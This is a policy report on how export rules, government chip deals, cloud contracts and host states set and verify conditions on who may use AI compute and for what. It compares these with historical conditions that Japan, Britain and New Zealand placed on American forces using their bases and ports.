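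Suppose an American company sells servers to a data center in Johor, Malaysia. If the purchase order states that the servers are for a tenant in Shenzhen, the company has actual knowledge of who will use them. Few buyers write this down, so the legal definition of knowledge also includes awareness of a high probability. If the order names no user, but the data center's only customer is a new Singapore firm that advertises itself as the research arm of a Shenzhen company, the seller has reason to know who the servers are for, even if its managers choose to believe otherwise.

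A *red flag* is a fact that should make the seller ask questions, though it may have an innocent explanation. A data center that orders far more servers than its building can power may be about to open a second site, or it may plan to resell the servers. The seller has to resolve the doubt before shipping. A data center's refusal to share its customer checks counts as a red flag under section 744.24.

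BIS forbids sellers from "self-blinding", which means deliberately avoiding awkward facts, for example by telling sales staff never to discuss tenants. If a seller does this, BIS can infer that it knew the facts.

Whether a shipment violates Section 744.24 depends on what the seller knew when it shipped. If the seller learns in March that servers it sent in January serve a prohibited tenant, that alone does not make the January shipment a violation. But BIS bars companies from proceeding with a transaction when they know that a violation has occurred or is about to occur, so the seller would have to stop and examine the next order closely. The data center operator would find it harder to claim ignorance, because it bills the tenant every month.

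### Four hard cases

The table applies the three meanings of destination to four cases. "Catches" means that a term using that meaning would cover the conduct, even if current American law has no such term.

| Case | Where the chips sit | Where the customer or its parent is based | Where the results take effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Chinese parent's Singapore subsidiary rents chips in Malaysia | Misses the rental | Catches | Depends on where the subsidiary uses the results |
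| A European firm trains a model in Norway for a Chinese client | Misses | Misses the firm, catches the client | Catches if the client uses the model in China |
| A foreign armed force runs inference in a neutral country to choose targets | Misses, unless the host state sets a term of its own | Catches only if the force's state is on the list | Catches |
| A permitted customer trains a model and then sends its weights abroad | Misses | Misses | Catches |

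BIS can control the delivery of the chips to Malaysia, but that control does not distinguish a data center serving Malaysian banks from one serving Chinese developers. The headquarters test covers the Singapore subsidiary because its ultimate parent is in China. A test based on effects would depend on facts that the data center may never learn, such as whether the subsidiary is running a service for shoppers in Singapore or training a model to send to its parent.

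BIS's treatment of the subsidiary is less clear if it buys chips instead of renting them. The January rule's presumption of denial may no longer apply, because A&O Shearman describes the November policy as case-by-case review for certain lower-performance chips going to China or to companies based there.

**The European firm.** Norway is not one of the countries singled out for location-based licenses, and the direct customer is European. BIS covers this case through the words "to or for". Holland & Knight report that BIS applies those words even to a customer that only takes part in training a model for a Chinese company. The evidence is in the contract between the firm and its client, which the data center normally has no right to see and would have to ask for.

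It is also unclear how many chips BIS would count toward the threshold when a model serves several customers. If the firm rents 5,000 H100s and uses 1,000 of them for the Chinese client's model, those 1,000 are enough to cross the threshold. But if the firm uses all 5,000 to train a general model for its own business and licenses it to twenty customers, one of them Chinese, BIS might count all of the chips, a share of them or none. The May 2025 statement has no threshold, so it could apply to a much smaller job, but only with knowledge of a WMD or military-intelligence use.

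Only the third meaning of destination reliably covers the armed force, because its strikes may land in a country that has neither the chips nor the customer. If the force belongs to a state outside Group D:5, the headquarters test does not apply. If it belongs to a D:5 state, the test still might not apply, because BIS wrote section 744.24 about "companies" and an army is not a company. BIS's older controls on military users may fill that gap. A force might also need only 100 H100s to sort images of possible targets, which is about an eighth of the threshold.

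Whether a condition covers the targeting also depends on the level at which it defines end use. A ban on military use would cover it, but the May 2025 statement would not, because it concerns training. A term about WMD would not cover attacks with ordinary bombs, and one about military intelligence might apply only if an intelligence unit did the work. The host state could forbid the use of its data centers for targeting, but the armed force would hold most of the evidence that a particular answer led to a particular strike.

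Suppose a Canadian company rents chips in Germany, trains a model for its own use and later sends the weights to a buyer in Shanghai. The rental was permitted. A model with 100 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in about 27 minutes. The buyer can then use the model without the German chips.

The AI Diffusion Rule would have required a license to send some advanced weights abroad. BIS removed that control in November, so the case depends largely on when the sale was agreed. If the Canadian company had agreed to the sale before training, it would have been training the model for a Chinese company, as in the Norwegian example. Agreeing to the sale during the rental might count as a change of use. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that chips already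 in a data center can need a new authorization if their use changes in this way. If the company decides to sell only after the rental has ended, nobody is providing compute to or for the buyer, and section 744.24 probably does not apply. This is odd, because sending a file abroad is much more like a traditional export than renting out a chip is.

### The objection to headquarters tests

The best argument against headquarters tests is that where a company is based is weak evidence of what it will do with compute. The license requirement covers a Chinese company doing drug research but not an arms developer from an unlisted country. Heim and Egan opposed blanket country limits in 2023 and wanted BIS to restrict large-scale compute for named companies of concern, such as those on the Entity List. They expected a broad ban to shrink the American share of the market, send customers to less regulated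 countries and encourage China to develop its own technology. A provider that turns a customer away also can no longer see how much compute that customer uses.

Supporters of a test based on headquarters reply that the alternatives are harder to enforce. A provider usually cannot see a customer's purpose, and a list of names covers only companies that BIS has already identified, which can still rent through unlisted affiliates. But a provider can look up a customer's headquarters and parent before the rental begins. The test also decides only who needs a license, so BIS can still approve harmless customers. Heim and Egan's advice was provisional, since they thought that the models of 2023 had not shown risks serious enough for strong restrictions, and that the United States could extend the limits beyond listed companies once models did.

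This reply is persuasive for companies that stay where they are but weaker for companies that move. A founder can create a new parent company in Singapore, transfer the staff and leave the Chinese company behind as a shell. The ownership checks that BIS expects would reveal any remaining Chinese shareholders. Holland & Knight think BIS may be reading "ultimate parent" to include control as well as ownership, in which case a Chinese investor that controls the new company through voting rights could still bring it under the rule. A company that has really cut its ties would fall outside the rule, as it probably should. The hardest company to judge is one that has no Chinese shareholders but still takes instructions from Beijing, because those instructions would not appear in a share register.

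## Terms set by government deals, cloud companies and host countries

Many terms of access to AI computing are set outside general export rules, which are public and apply to every company that fits their wording. A government negotiates these terms with one buyer, a compute provider writes them into a contract, or a host country attaches them to running a data center on its territory. They can go further than export rules because they can include anything both sides accept, but outsiders often see only a summary of them.

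### The Gulf chip agreements

Until 2025 the United States blocked most large shipments of AI chips to the Gulf states, fearing that the chips would reach China. The policy changed in May 2025, when President Trump visited the region. The US Commerce Department's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* announced a 1-gigawatt data center, the first part of a planned 5-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi, and promised that it would meet "robust US security standards". The department did not name the standards or explain who could use the computing and for what. The two governments gave themselves 30 days to set up a working group to monitor progress.

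The White House gave a little more detail, according to *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*, a Reuters report published by KSL. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) promised to align its national security regulations with American ones and to protect American technology against diversion. It also made a promise unrelated to security, to pay for data centers in the United States at least as large as those in the UAE. Outsiders can't easily tell whether Washington would withhold chips as readily if the UAE failed to make that investment as it would if a server went missing.

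The US granted licenses in stages. In October 2025 it approved chips for the UAE, but only for American companies such as Oracle, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks*. G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, was still negotiating. Varma's *G42 gets US approval for advanced AI chip exports* quotes Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, as saying his company had to meet "very strict conditions". Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, also gave American officials guarantees. In Bloomberg Government's *Saudi AI Chief Vows to Avoid Huawei Tech* (2025), its chief executive said one was a promise not to buy equipment from the Chinese company Huawei.

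In November 2025, the US Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 NVIDIA GB300 chips (*Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*). At 54,000 TPP per chip, each allowance comes to 1.89 billion TPP, about 157 times what a foreign data center can now provide to restricted-country companies without a license.

Both approvals depend on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the department did not describe. It added that BIS was "engaging with the companies regarding these requirements", so the details may not have been final at the time. People familiar with the deals told Bloomberg, in a story carried by The Edge Singapore, that the wider agreements include terms against diversion to adversary countries, but they declined to describe the security conditions on the chips. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi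 Arabia* (January 2026) still called for the requirements to be made public.

The public knows that conditions exist and that BIS has promised to monitor them, but the official announcements do not say whether Humain may rent chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary, whether American inspectors can enter the buildings unannounced, or what either company has to report.

In July 2026 BIS stopped requiring individual licenses for AI chips going to the UAE if the final recipient and all end users are on a published list, according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). Other shipments of these chips to the UAE still need a license. The July change is the source of the exception for preapproved entities that lawyers mention in their accounts of the November rule. The list covers the UAE's government agencies, including its armed forces, and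 eight American companies and their subsidiaries. It also includes G42 and its cloud business, Core42. Other companies can apply, and the Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide.

G42 and Core42 are approved only until April 6, 2027. To keep their approval, they must become "U.S. companies" by then or apply again. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) points out that BIS did not define the phrase. The phrase could mean anything from registering a new parent company in Delaware to selling a majority stake to Americans.

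The July rule may have weakened the earlier conditions. BIS attached its 2025 security and reporting requirements to approvals for particular purchases, but it listed none for companies that now receive chips without a license. The old requirements may still apply under documents that neither government has published. G42 must still obey the general end-use controls, so its place on the list does not let it supply large amounts of compute to Chinese companies.

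It is also unclear whether a customer that rents G42's chips remotely counts as an "end user". If so, G42 could rent license-free chips only to others on the list, which would exclude most businesses that a commercial cloud serves.

Saudi Arabia has no comparable list, and Humain still depends on American approvals. In October 2026, Humain announced plans with NVIDIA for about 27,000 more chips, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). Humain will dedicate 50 of the plan's 84 megawatts to one unnamed American client. BIS may well know who the client is, but outsiders can't check whether it meets the terms.

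Washington has used the operator's nationality as a safeguard in Qatar. According to Wilkins's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips*, it approved 300,000 chips for the country on November 23, 2026. Up to 200,000 will go to data centers in Qatar owned by American companies, and the rest to QAI, a state-owned AI company. BIS has more ways to punish an American owner than a foreign buyer, because the American owner has staff, assets and other business within reach of American courts.

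### G42's framework and Pax Silica

G42 has published more about its own controls than the U.S. government has about its conditions. According to the company release in AAP's *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*, G42 runs its licensed chips inside what it calls a Regulated Technology Environment, which it says the Commerce Department approved. The environment includes staff screening, restricted entry to buildings and systems, continuous logging and the separation of regulated computing from the rest. These are mostly defenses against theft and intrusion, and would do little to stop an approved customer from using the chips for a forbidden purpose.

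In 2026 G42 announced plans to add an Assurance Compute Framework. Its main part is a "Common Operating Picture", a system meant to show continuously where the American chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorized. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* describes the system as a pilot that gives American partners a real-time view. G42 also plans to use cryptography to track *tokens*, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes.

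Suppose an approved logistics company in Abu Dhabi uses a model on G42's chips. A tamper-proof log could show that the company's account processed 10 million tokens on Tuesday, and on which chips. Someone would have to read the text to learn whether it concerned delivery vans or military convoys. The embassy describes the system as checking that no prohibited person or company uses the clusters, so "authorized use" probably means use by an authorized user. The system would then provide useful evidence about customers but weak evidence about end use.

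The arrangement also depends heavily on G42, which would run the system that reports on G42's own conduct. Neither the company nor the embassy names an outside auditor. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, welcomed the framework as "voluntary". If it is voluntary, G42 could scale it back without breaking a license condition, although doing so shortly before April 2027 would be unwise.

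The embassy describes an older assurance agreement between Microsoft and G42 as binding. The companies signed it when Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion partnership with G42 in April 2024. They developed it with both governments, and it covers cybersecurity, export controls, data protection and responsible AI.

G42 hopes that other countries in Pax Silica will copy its framework. Pax Silica is an American-led group of countries that cooperate on supply chains for AI and chips. The UAE signed its declaration in January 2026, joining Japan, South Korea, Britain, Singapore and others, and the EU followed in June, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). The American and Emirati commitments in UAE Preferred's *UAE Joins Pax Silica Reinforcing US Technology Partnership* cover secure supply chains and reducing dependence on single suppliers, but they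 are too general to settle what a member's data centers may compute. Pax Silica could help with verification if its members agreed on a common format for evidence about chips, but for now that is only G42's proposal.

### Microsoft and an Israeli military unit

Cloud companies publish acceptable-use rules but rarely announce that they have enforced them against a government. Microsoft did so on September 25, 2025, when Brad Smith told employees it had "ceased and disabled" a set of services to a unit of Israel's Ministry of Defense.

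In August 2025 the *Guardian*, with an Israeli-Palestinian outlet and a Hebrew-language one, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's electronic surveillance agency, was storing very large numbers of recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft's standard terms forbid customers to use its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. After the report, the company opened a review, with an outside law firm, of whether Israel's defense ministry had broken that term.

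Smith said the reviewers did not open the customer's files, because Microsoft had promised its customers privacy. They instead examined Microsoft's own business records, including financial statements, internal documents and staff messages. These records supported parts of the *Guardian*'s account, such as the ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands.

Such records can show how much storage a customer bought, where it was and when use increased. Staff messages may show what the customer asked engineers to build. None of this proves that a particular file is a phone call, whose call it is, or whether an analyst used it to choose a target. Microsoft confirmed only "elements" of the reporting, but it could still act because a provider can suspend a service under its contract on weaker evidence than a prosecutor would need.

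The case also shows how much Microsoft depended on outsiders to learn how its technology was used. In May 2025, after an earlier review, it had reported no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, while admitting that it could not see what customers did on their own servers. The journalists, who had sources inside the unit and leaked documents, learned more than the company had from its records.

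Microsoft continued to provide the ministry with other services, including cybersecurity. It could enforce its term only on its own computers, and the *Guardian* reported that the unit had moved its data out of the EU within days of the August article and planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud.

### Anthropic's customers and its dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, mostly sells access to finished models, not raw computing capacity. In September 2025 it changed its terms to exclude companies that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in places where it does not offer its products, such as China. The exclusion applies wherever the customer operates. Anthropic had found that Chinese groups were using subsidiaries in other countries to get access.

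A customer can lose access under Anthropic's ownership term without misusing the service. The term differs slightly from BIS's test, which looks for a company's headquarters and ultimate parent. Suppose a Shanghai company owns 30% of a Singapore startup, a Shenzhen company owns 25% and the local founders own 45%. The startup may have no parent in BIS's sense, but Anthropic would exclude it if the two Chinese stakes count together, since they total 55%.

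Anthropic also limits what its customers may do. In early 2026 the US Department of Defense refused to accept two of those limits, which barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted to be able to use Claude for any lawful purpose. In a public statement on February 26, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to drop the two limits. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a firm out of defense work. Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

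The dispute was about who should set the limits, not about whether the department had broken them. Department officials argued that the law already restricts what the military can do and that a contractor should not add a veto. Amodei replied that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that the law had not caught up with the surveillance that AI makes possible. Microsoft could withdraw services from a foreign ministry at the cost of some revenue, but Anthropic was dealing with its own government, which could retaliate with powers ordinary customers lack.

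### NVIDIA's reported limit on Chinese business

A supplier can also set terms for a compute provider's sales to its own customers. In early November 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that NVIDIA had told cloud companies to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese customers. NVIDIA neither confirmed nor denied the report, according to Yeni Şafak's *Nvidia orders partners to cut China exposure*. Reuters could not immediately verify it, according to The Standard's *Nvidia orders data centre clients to reduce China exposure, FT reports*.

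The newspaper's sources said NVIDIA's sales staff had been passing on the instruction verbally since the summer. It reportedly applies worldwide, but only to future contracts. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tells data center operators to limit business from Chinese customers* adds that NVIDIA does not appear to have put the policy in any official document.

Without a written text, operators cannot be sure what NVIDIA is counting. TechRadar's *Nvidia reportedly tells data center customers to trim exposure* refers to 51% of revenue in one place and 51% of services in another. CNBC's *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against serving Chinese firms*, citing Singh, describes the limit as 50% of the chips an operator rents out. An operator that rents 600 older chips to Chinese customers at $1 an hour and 400 newer ones to everyone else at $3 would have 60% of its rented chips with Chinese customers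 but earn only a third of its revenue from them. It would exceed a 50% limit on chips but not on revenue.

NVIDIA's reported 49% limit is close to BIS's test for an "exclusive or primary" remote user, which may be why the company chose it. The November rule made the limit much less important. Under NVIDIA's limit, a data center with 10,000 H100s could give Chinese customers 4,900 of them, but it now needs a license to give them more than 757. NVIDIA's limit is stricter than the rule only at sites with fewer than about 1,550 H100s.

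After BIS announced the rule, CNBC reported that companies selling NVIDIA's chips had told "neoclouds", firms that specialize in renting out AI chips, to drop all Chinese customers if they wanted more hardware. BIS does not require this, since it allows rentals below its threshold. But a seller can check for Chinese customers more easily than it can add up a changing number of chips, and it risks penalties if it gets the sum wrong. The stricter demand burdens harmless customers and the neoclouds. Even under the 51% limit, a Singapore provider had said that it was hard to find enough customers outside America.

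### What host states ask data centers to disclose

Malaysia's planned disclosures of chip imports and power use would let its government track incoming chips. Since July 2025, the country has also required anyone exporting or transshipping high-performance American AI chips to get a permit and give 30 days' notice. Together, the two requirements would let officials estimate how many chips should still be in the country. Humain's plans imply about 2.3 kilowatts for each NVIDIA B300 chip, including the equipment around it. At that rate, a site with 10,000 reported chips would draw about 23 megawatts. If it draws only 3, it may be idle or half-built, or its chips may be elsewhere.

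The EU requires more reporting, though for environmental reasons. Under its 2023 energy efficiency directive, data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment must report every year on details including their location, owner, energy and water use, and data traffic. At Humain's ratio of power to chips, a site with roughly 210 B300 chips would reach 500 kilowatts, which happens to be close to BIS's threshold of 223 chips. European operators do not have to report who their customers are or what they compute.

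The directive also exempts data centers that serve only defense or civil protection, so European governments receive the least information about the sites where military use is most likely.

No host state appears to have published a rule that limits what foreign armed forces may compute on its soil. The reports that Malaysia and the EU require would not reveal such use, because they count the electricity used for a foreign army's storage together with that used for a bank's. In the Unit 8200 case, much of the data was in the Netherlands, but an American company decided to suspend the service. A European government might have acted under data protection law, which covers personal information and not military operations as such.

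### Who decides that a user has broken the terms

| | Government deal | Company contract | Host-state rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can trigger suspension | A broken license condition, an expiry date or a change of policy | Forbidden use, the customer's ownership or its share of Chinese business | A missing report or permit |
| Who decides | The Commerce Department | The provider or supplier | The host's regulator, usually subject to its courts |
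| What the user loses | Approval for further chips | The service, or its next delivery of chips | Money, or permission to ship or operate |

An expiry date lets a government end an approval without proving a breach. If BIS does nothing, G42 and Core42 will lose their approval in April 2027 unless they have become American companies, though the chips already in Abu Dhabi would keep working. The deadline gives Washington a strong position in any argument over reports or inspections, but G42 cannot be sure that keeping every promise will be enough to keep its approval.

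Companies can act fastest. But cutting off a customer costs them money, so they may investigate customers most closely after bad publicity, as Microsoft did, or when their own supplies are at risk, as the neoclouds' are now. A customer can sue over a wrongful suspension, but the service stays off in the meantime. An operator that falls out with NVIDIA over a verbal instruction has even less recourse, because NVIDIA can decline its next order.

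Host states can send in inspectors, but their current rules concern reports and permits, so a regulator can penalize an operator for reporting a false power figure without checking what its computers were doing. Some host states also have a stake in the operator. For example, the Saudi state owns Humain through its wealth fund, so it would be investigating its own company if it looked for a breach there.

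## Conditions on the use of foreign military bases and ports

Japan, Britain, New Zealand and Spain have each set terms for American forces that use their territory. Parliamentary records, declassified documents and one official inquiry show how much each government knew about American compliance. Most of the terms concerned a ship's cargo or an aircraft's mission, which the host could rarely observe directly.

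### Japan and nuclear weapons in transit

On January 19, 1960, Japan and the United States signed a security treaty that let American forces use bases in Japan. In an exchange of notes the same day, they agreed that the United States would consult Japan before making major changes in the deployment of its forces into Japan, making major changes in their equipment, or using Japanese bases for combat operations other than in response to an attack on Japan ("The World and Japan" Database, 1960).

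The passage on consultation does not mention nuclear weapons, but Japanese governments told the public that bringing them into the country would require consultation. They also adopted the Three Non-Nuclear Principles, which barred Japan from producing, possessing or importing the weapons, as Tanaka and Wampler explain in *Nuclear Noh Drama*. Officials called bringing the weapons in "introduction", but the US government did not count a port call as introduction. Under its reading, a destroyer could carry a nuclear depth charge into a Japanese port and leave with it days later without having introduced it.

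The Japanese government could not settle the matter by asking about each ship, because the United States had a policy of neither confirming nor denying that a particular ship, aircraft or base held nuclear weapons. Officers had to apply the policy everywhere for it to work. If they answered "no" for nine ships and declined to answer for the tenth, an enemy would know that the tenth had the weapons. The policy also conflicted with prior consultation, because a request to bring in a nuclear-armed ship would have confirmed what was on board.

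Japanese ministers argued instead that no nuclear weapons could have entered, because Washington had never asked for consultation. That reasoning holds only if both governments agree on what requires consultation. According to The Japan Times' *Secret pacts existed; denials 'dishonest'*, the American ambassador, Edwin Reischauer, met Foreign Minister Masayoshi Ohira in April 1963, and the two reportedly confirmed a secret pact that let nuclear-armed navy ships into Japanese ports. If so, Ohira knew by then that the lack of requests did not show that Japanese ports were free of nuclear weapons. Japanese governments denied any such pact for decades afterwards.

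The term on combat operations also had a hidden exception. A confidential American summary, published by the National Security Archive, a research institute, lists combat operations launched from Japan among the matters that required consultation. But according to the specialist blog Arms Control Wonk (2010), Japan had also promised in 1960 that American forces could use the bases without consultation in an emergency on the Korean Peninsula. The published notes left out this promise, so anyone who read only those notes would have misunderstood what American forces were free to do.

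The Japanese public learned of the pacts largely from American archives and former officials. In 2000 the chair of the Japanese Communist Party, Tetsuzo Fuwa, released a "Record of Discussion" that the foreign minister and the American ambassador had signed in 1960. In 2009, shortly before the long-ruling Liberal Democratic Party lost an election, several former senior diplomats disclosed the nuclear deal. The new government opened an investigation, and a Foreign Ministry expert panel published its report on March 9, 2010. Kyodo News' *Panel confirms Japan-U.S. secret pacts, leads to gov't policy shift* (2010) describes the result as ending decades of official denial.

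The panel concluded that the two governments had "tacitly agreed" not to treat port calls and transit as introduction, but it did not find an explicit agreement, according to Japan Press Weekly's *Government reports on Japan-U.S secret pacts* (2010). The newspaper belongs to the Communist Party, which disputed the panel's conclusion, citing two American documents as evidence that Washington had explained its interpretation in official meetings from the beginning and that Tokyo had accepted it.

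Whether there was a breach depends on which account is correct. If Tokyo accepted the American interpretation, the US Navy kept its agreement and the Japanese government misled its public. If Tokyo only avoided the subject, each government could believe its interpretation applied, and the condition failed because nobody had defined its main word.

The ministry's files could not fully resolve the question. The Japan Times' *Holes in diplomatic history* (2010) reports that Kazuhiko Togo, a former head of the ministry's Treaties Bureau, told a parliamentary committee that he had put 58 documents on the secret agreement into five red boxes and given them to his successor with a list. The panel found many key documents missing, and Kyodo mentions a media report that the ministry had ordered staff to dispose of some. The panel also regretted that accounts of Japan's diplomatic history were mainly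 in other countries' records.

### Detainee flights through Diego Garcia

Diego Garcia, an island in the British Indian Ocean Territory, has a large American base. Britain made the territory available for both countries' defense purposes in 1966. A 1976 agreement on the base required the American commander and the senior British officer to tell each other about planned ship and aircraft movements in normal circumstances. Other uses needed a joint decision by the two governments. Britain could be told that a plane would land without learning who was on board.

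After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the CIA secretly moved terrorism suspects between countries, a practice known as rendition. Britain held that the United States needed its permission to move them through British territory. In December 2005 the foreign secretary, Jack Straw, told parliament that officials had searched carefully and found no occasion on which Washington had asked. BBC News' *In full* (2008) reproduces a statement in which a later foreign secretary quoted him. Like the Japanese ministers, Straw relied on the absence of a request as evidence. Britain also had explicit American assurances that no such flights had used the island.

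Britain had few people on Diego Garcia who could have tested those assurances. In *The truth about rendition*, Carey (2008) counted three or four British police officers among about 3,500 people there, 1,000 of them American military personnel. He described the officers as busy confiscating drugs and pornographic DVDs, not collecting evidence about how the Americans used the island.

On February 21, 2008, Foreign Secretary David Miliband told parliament that the assurances had been wrong. Two American planes, each carrying one detainee, had refueled on Diego Garcia during rendition flights in 2002, according to Worthington's *David Miliband admits that two “extraordinary rendition” flights refuelled at Diego Garcia*. JURIST's *CIA rendition flights refueled on UK Indian Ocean island* (2008) reports that Miliband blamed an error in an earlier American search of records. American officials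 had told Britain about the flights only the week before. The CIA's director, Michael Hayden, said that the agency had supplied the earlier information "in good faith", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *CIA rendition flights landed in British territories*.

Britain learned of the mistake because the Americans searched again and admitted it. This is to their credit and is consistent with an honest error. But the people who made the correction had also made the first search, and Britain had no records of its own to show whether the second search was complete.

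The arrangements that followed were more specific. Miliband said his officials would list every flight that had prompted concerns about rendition through British territory and ask Washington about them. Such a list is harder to answer carelessly than a general question, because someone has to look up each flight. Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice confirmed that the United States would not carry out renditions through British territory or airspace without express permission. Later in 2008 Miliband reported American confirmation that there had been no other cases. Amnesty International UK's *Miliband on Rendition* called the British government "soft on the USA". The group had reason to be dissatisfied, since the answers still came only from the United States, the government under suspicion.

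### New Zealand's own assessment

New Zealand's nuclear-free policy barred ships carrying nuclear weapons from its ports. In 1985 the United States asked to send the destroyer USS *Buchanan*, which was not nuclear-powered but could carry nuclear weapons. Because the United States would neither confirm nor deny whether its ships carried nuclear weapons, New Zealand could not expect to be told whether the *Buchanan* did.

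New Zealand refused the visit by the *Buchanan* because the ship might have been carrying nuclear weapons. The United States then suspended its obligations to New Zealand under ANZUS, the two countries' defense treaty with Australia, according to *Aotearoa-New Zealand’s Nuclear Prohibition Law*. The public never found out whether the ship was carrying any, and the government did not need to know to apply its policy.

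Parliament put this approach into law in June 1987. Section 9 of the *New Zealand Nuclear Free Zone, Disarmament, and Arms Control Act 1987* (NZLII, 1987) requires the prime minister to consider all relevant information and advice, including on strategic and security interests. But the prime minister can approve a foreign warship only if "satisfied" that it will not carry a nuclear explosive device when it enters New Zealand's internal waters. As the section is worded, strategic interests might justify refusing a ship, but they cannot justify admitting one that fails the weapons test.

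Officials at the New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade assess the capability of each visiting vessel themselves, including any nuclear capability, according to the ministry's *Diplomatic Clearances For Aircraft and Vessels* (2026). The visitor does not have to declare anything. Officials apply a similar test to military aircraft. New Zealand law also bars nuclear-powered ships, and this ban is easier to enforce because navies do not hide which of their ships have reactors.

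This method depends on the prime minister's judgment, and one who badly wants a visit to go ahead could be "satisfied" too easily. It also excludes ships that could carry nuclear weapons but don't, so New Zealand may have lost an ally's protection over the *Buchanan* for no benefit. And although no American officer has to speak, each approval shows the world that New Zealand thinks the ship is free of nuclear weapons, which undermines the secrecy the navy wants to keep.

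The assessments became easier after President George H. W. Bush ordered tactical nuclear weapons off American surface ships in 1991. In 2016 New Zealand approved a visit by the destroyer USS *Sampson*, the first by an American warship in more than thirty years. The United States had kept its policy on individual ships and New Zealand had kept its law, but New Zealand could be confident about the *Sampson* because of what was publicly known about American surface ships in general.

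### Britain and "defensive" strikes on Iran

Britain refused to let the United States use its bases for the opening US and Israeli strikes on Iran on February 28, 2026. Just Security's *The United Kingdom’s Use of Force Against Iran* links the refusal to the attorney general's concern that Britain could become complicit in an unlawful act.

On March 1, after Iran had fired missiles and drones at neighboring countries, Prime Minister Keir Starmer accepted a narrower request to let American forces use British bases to destroy Iranian missiles in their depots or at their launchers (*PM statement on Iran*, 2026). He told MPs that this use was "strictly limited to agreed defensive purposes" and that Britain had not joined American offensive operations (Starmer, *Prime Minister's Oral Statement on Iran*, 2026).

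On March 20 ministers extended the permission to missile sites and other capabilities that Iran was using to attack ships in the Strait of Hormuz, according to the House of Commons Library's *Lebanon and the end of UN Interim Force in Lebanon’s mandate*. The paper names the bases as Diego Garcia and RAF Fairford in Gloucestershire. Three days later, in the Commons debate reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2026), James MacCleary of the Liberal Democrats asked whether the definition of "defensive" had changed. Defence Secretary John Healey replied that the principles had not changed, because the targets were still Iranian sites attacking Britain's interests and partners. The permission now covered more targets for the same purpose.

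Healey clearly excluded strikes on Iranian power plants from the permissions, but the rest of the boundary is less distinct. When an MP asked in May how the government defined defensive operations, the armed forces minister, Al Carns, referred to the legal summary of March 1 (Parallel Parliament, *USA: Airspace and Military Bases*, 2026). Ministers had published that summary 19 days before they added the Hormuz sites. Chatham House's *UK arguments for US operations from its bases blur the line* (2026) questions whether the distinction between defensive and offensive operations is realistic in a theater of war. A radar station, for example, may help Iran both fire at Gulf cities and defend against American bombers, so destroying it would serve defensive and offensive purposes.

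The government has revealed little about how it checks compliance. Healey told MPs that an established system for requesting the use of bases ensured the Americans respected the permissions, but he did not describe it. When an MP asked whether the government would assess each use of a base, Carns answered that it considers permissions "on a case-by-case basis" (Parallel Parliament's *Iran: Military Bases* (2026)). He did not confirm whether the government approves individual targets (UK Defence Journal's *UK confirms limits on US strikes launched from British bases*). In April he declined for security reasons to discuss foreign operations (Parallel Parliament's *Iran: Armed Conflict* (2026)). A June answer again mentions only case-by-case permission (UK Parliament's *Iran: Armed Conflict* (2026)).

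Drone Wars UK's *The use of Fairford air base for US military strikes against Iran* (2026) argues that Britain probably cannot verify the limit. Eighteen American bombers arrived at Fairford between March 6 and 13, and missions began on March 10. American commanders assign the targets from operations centers outside Britain. Some crews may not receive a target until they are in the air, as happened with bombers from Fairford during the 2003 Iraq war. Almost all the flights stayed off public flight trackers, and screens at the base hid from observers which bombs crews were loading.

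Drone Wars UK campaigns against these strikes, and its conclusion is partly a guess based on what the government has not disclosed. British officials may see much more than the public does, so outsiders cannot tell whether a secret system of checks is strong or weak. Britain had also sent military planners to US Central Command, which runs the campaign, although Healey described their job as developing options for the strait rather than checking targets.

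Britain could check the limit at three points, and each would leave something out:

- Before takeoff, British officials could approve a list of targets. This would miss any target that commanders choose during the flight.
- During the mission, a British officer in the operations center could hold a "red card", the power to veto a strike. Allies use red cards mainly to control their own aircraft, and Drone Wars UK doubts that Britain could veto an American one.
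- After landing, officials could compare the flight's times and missing bombs with satellite images of the damage.

The last check can fail in a busy air campaign, even though it sounds the most independent. Suppose a bomber leaves Fairford loaded with weapons and returns without them, and satellite images show new damage at a missile depot and a power plant. If aircraft from other bases were also flying that day, the images would not show which aircraft hit the plant. Britain would need the American mission report, so it would again be relying on the user's account. It could still ask for the complete records of a few flights that it picked itself, which would make false reporting riskier.

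Britain also has a reason to avoid learning too much about the targets. Under the international rule that Drone Wars UK cites, a state can be complicit in another's unlawful act if it helps while knowing the circumstances of the act. A government that received every target list would find it harder to plead ignorance if one of the targets proved unlawful. That defence might fail anyway, but a lawyer could reasonably worry about losing it.

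Some MPs wanted parliament to do the checking. On March 4 the Liberal Democrat MP Calum Miller introduced a bill to give the Intelligence and Security Committee, which examines secret matters, the power to oversee American operations from British bases and receive information about them. Westminster Brief's *United States Military and Security Operations (Oversight) Bill* (2026) records no progress on the bill beyond its introduction.

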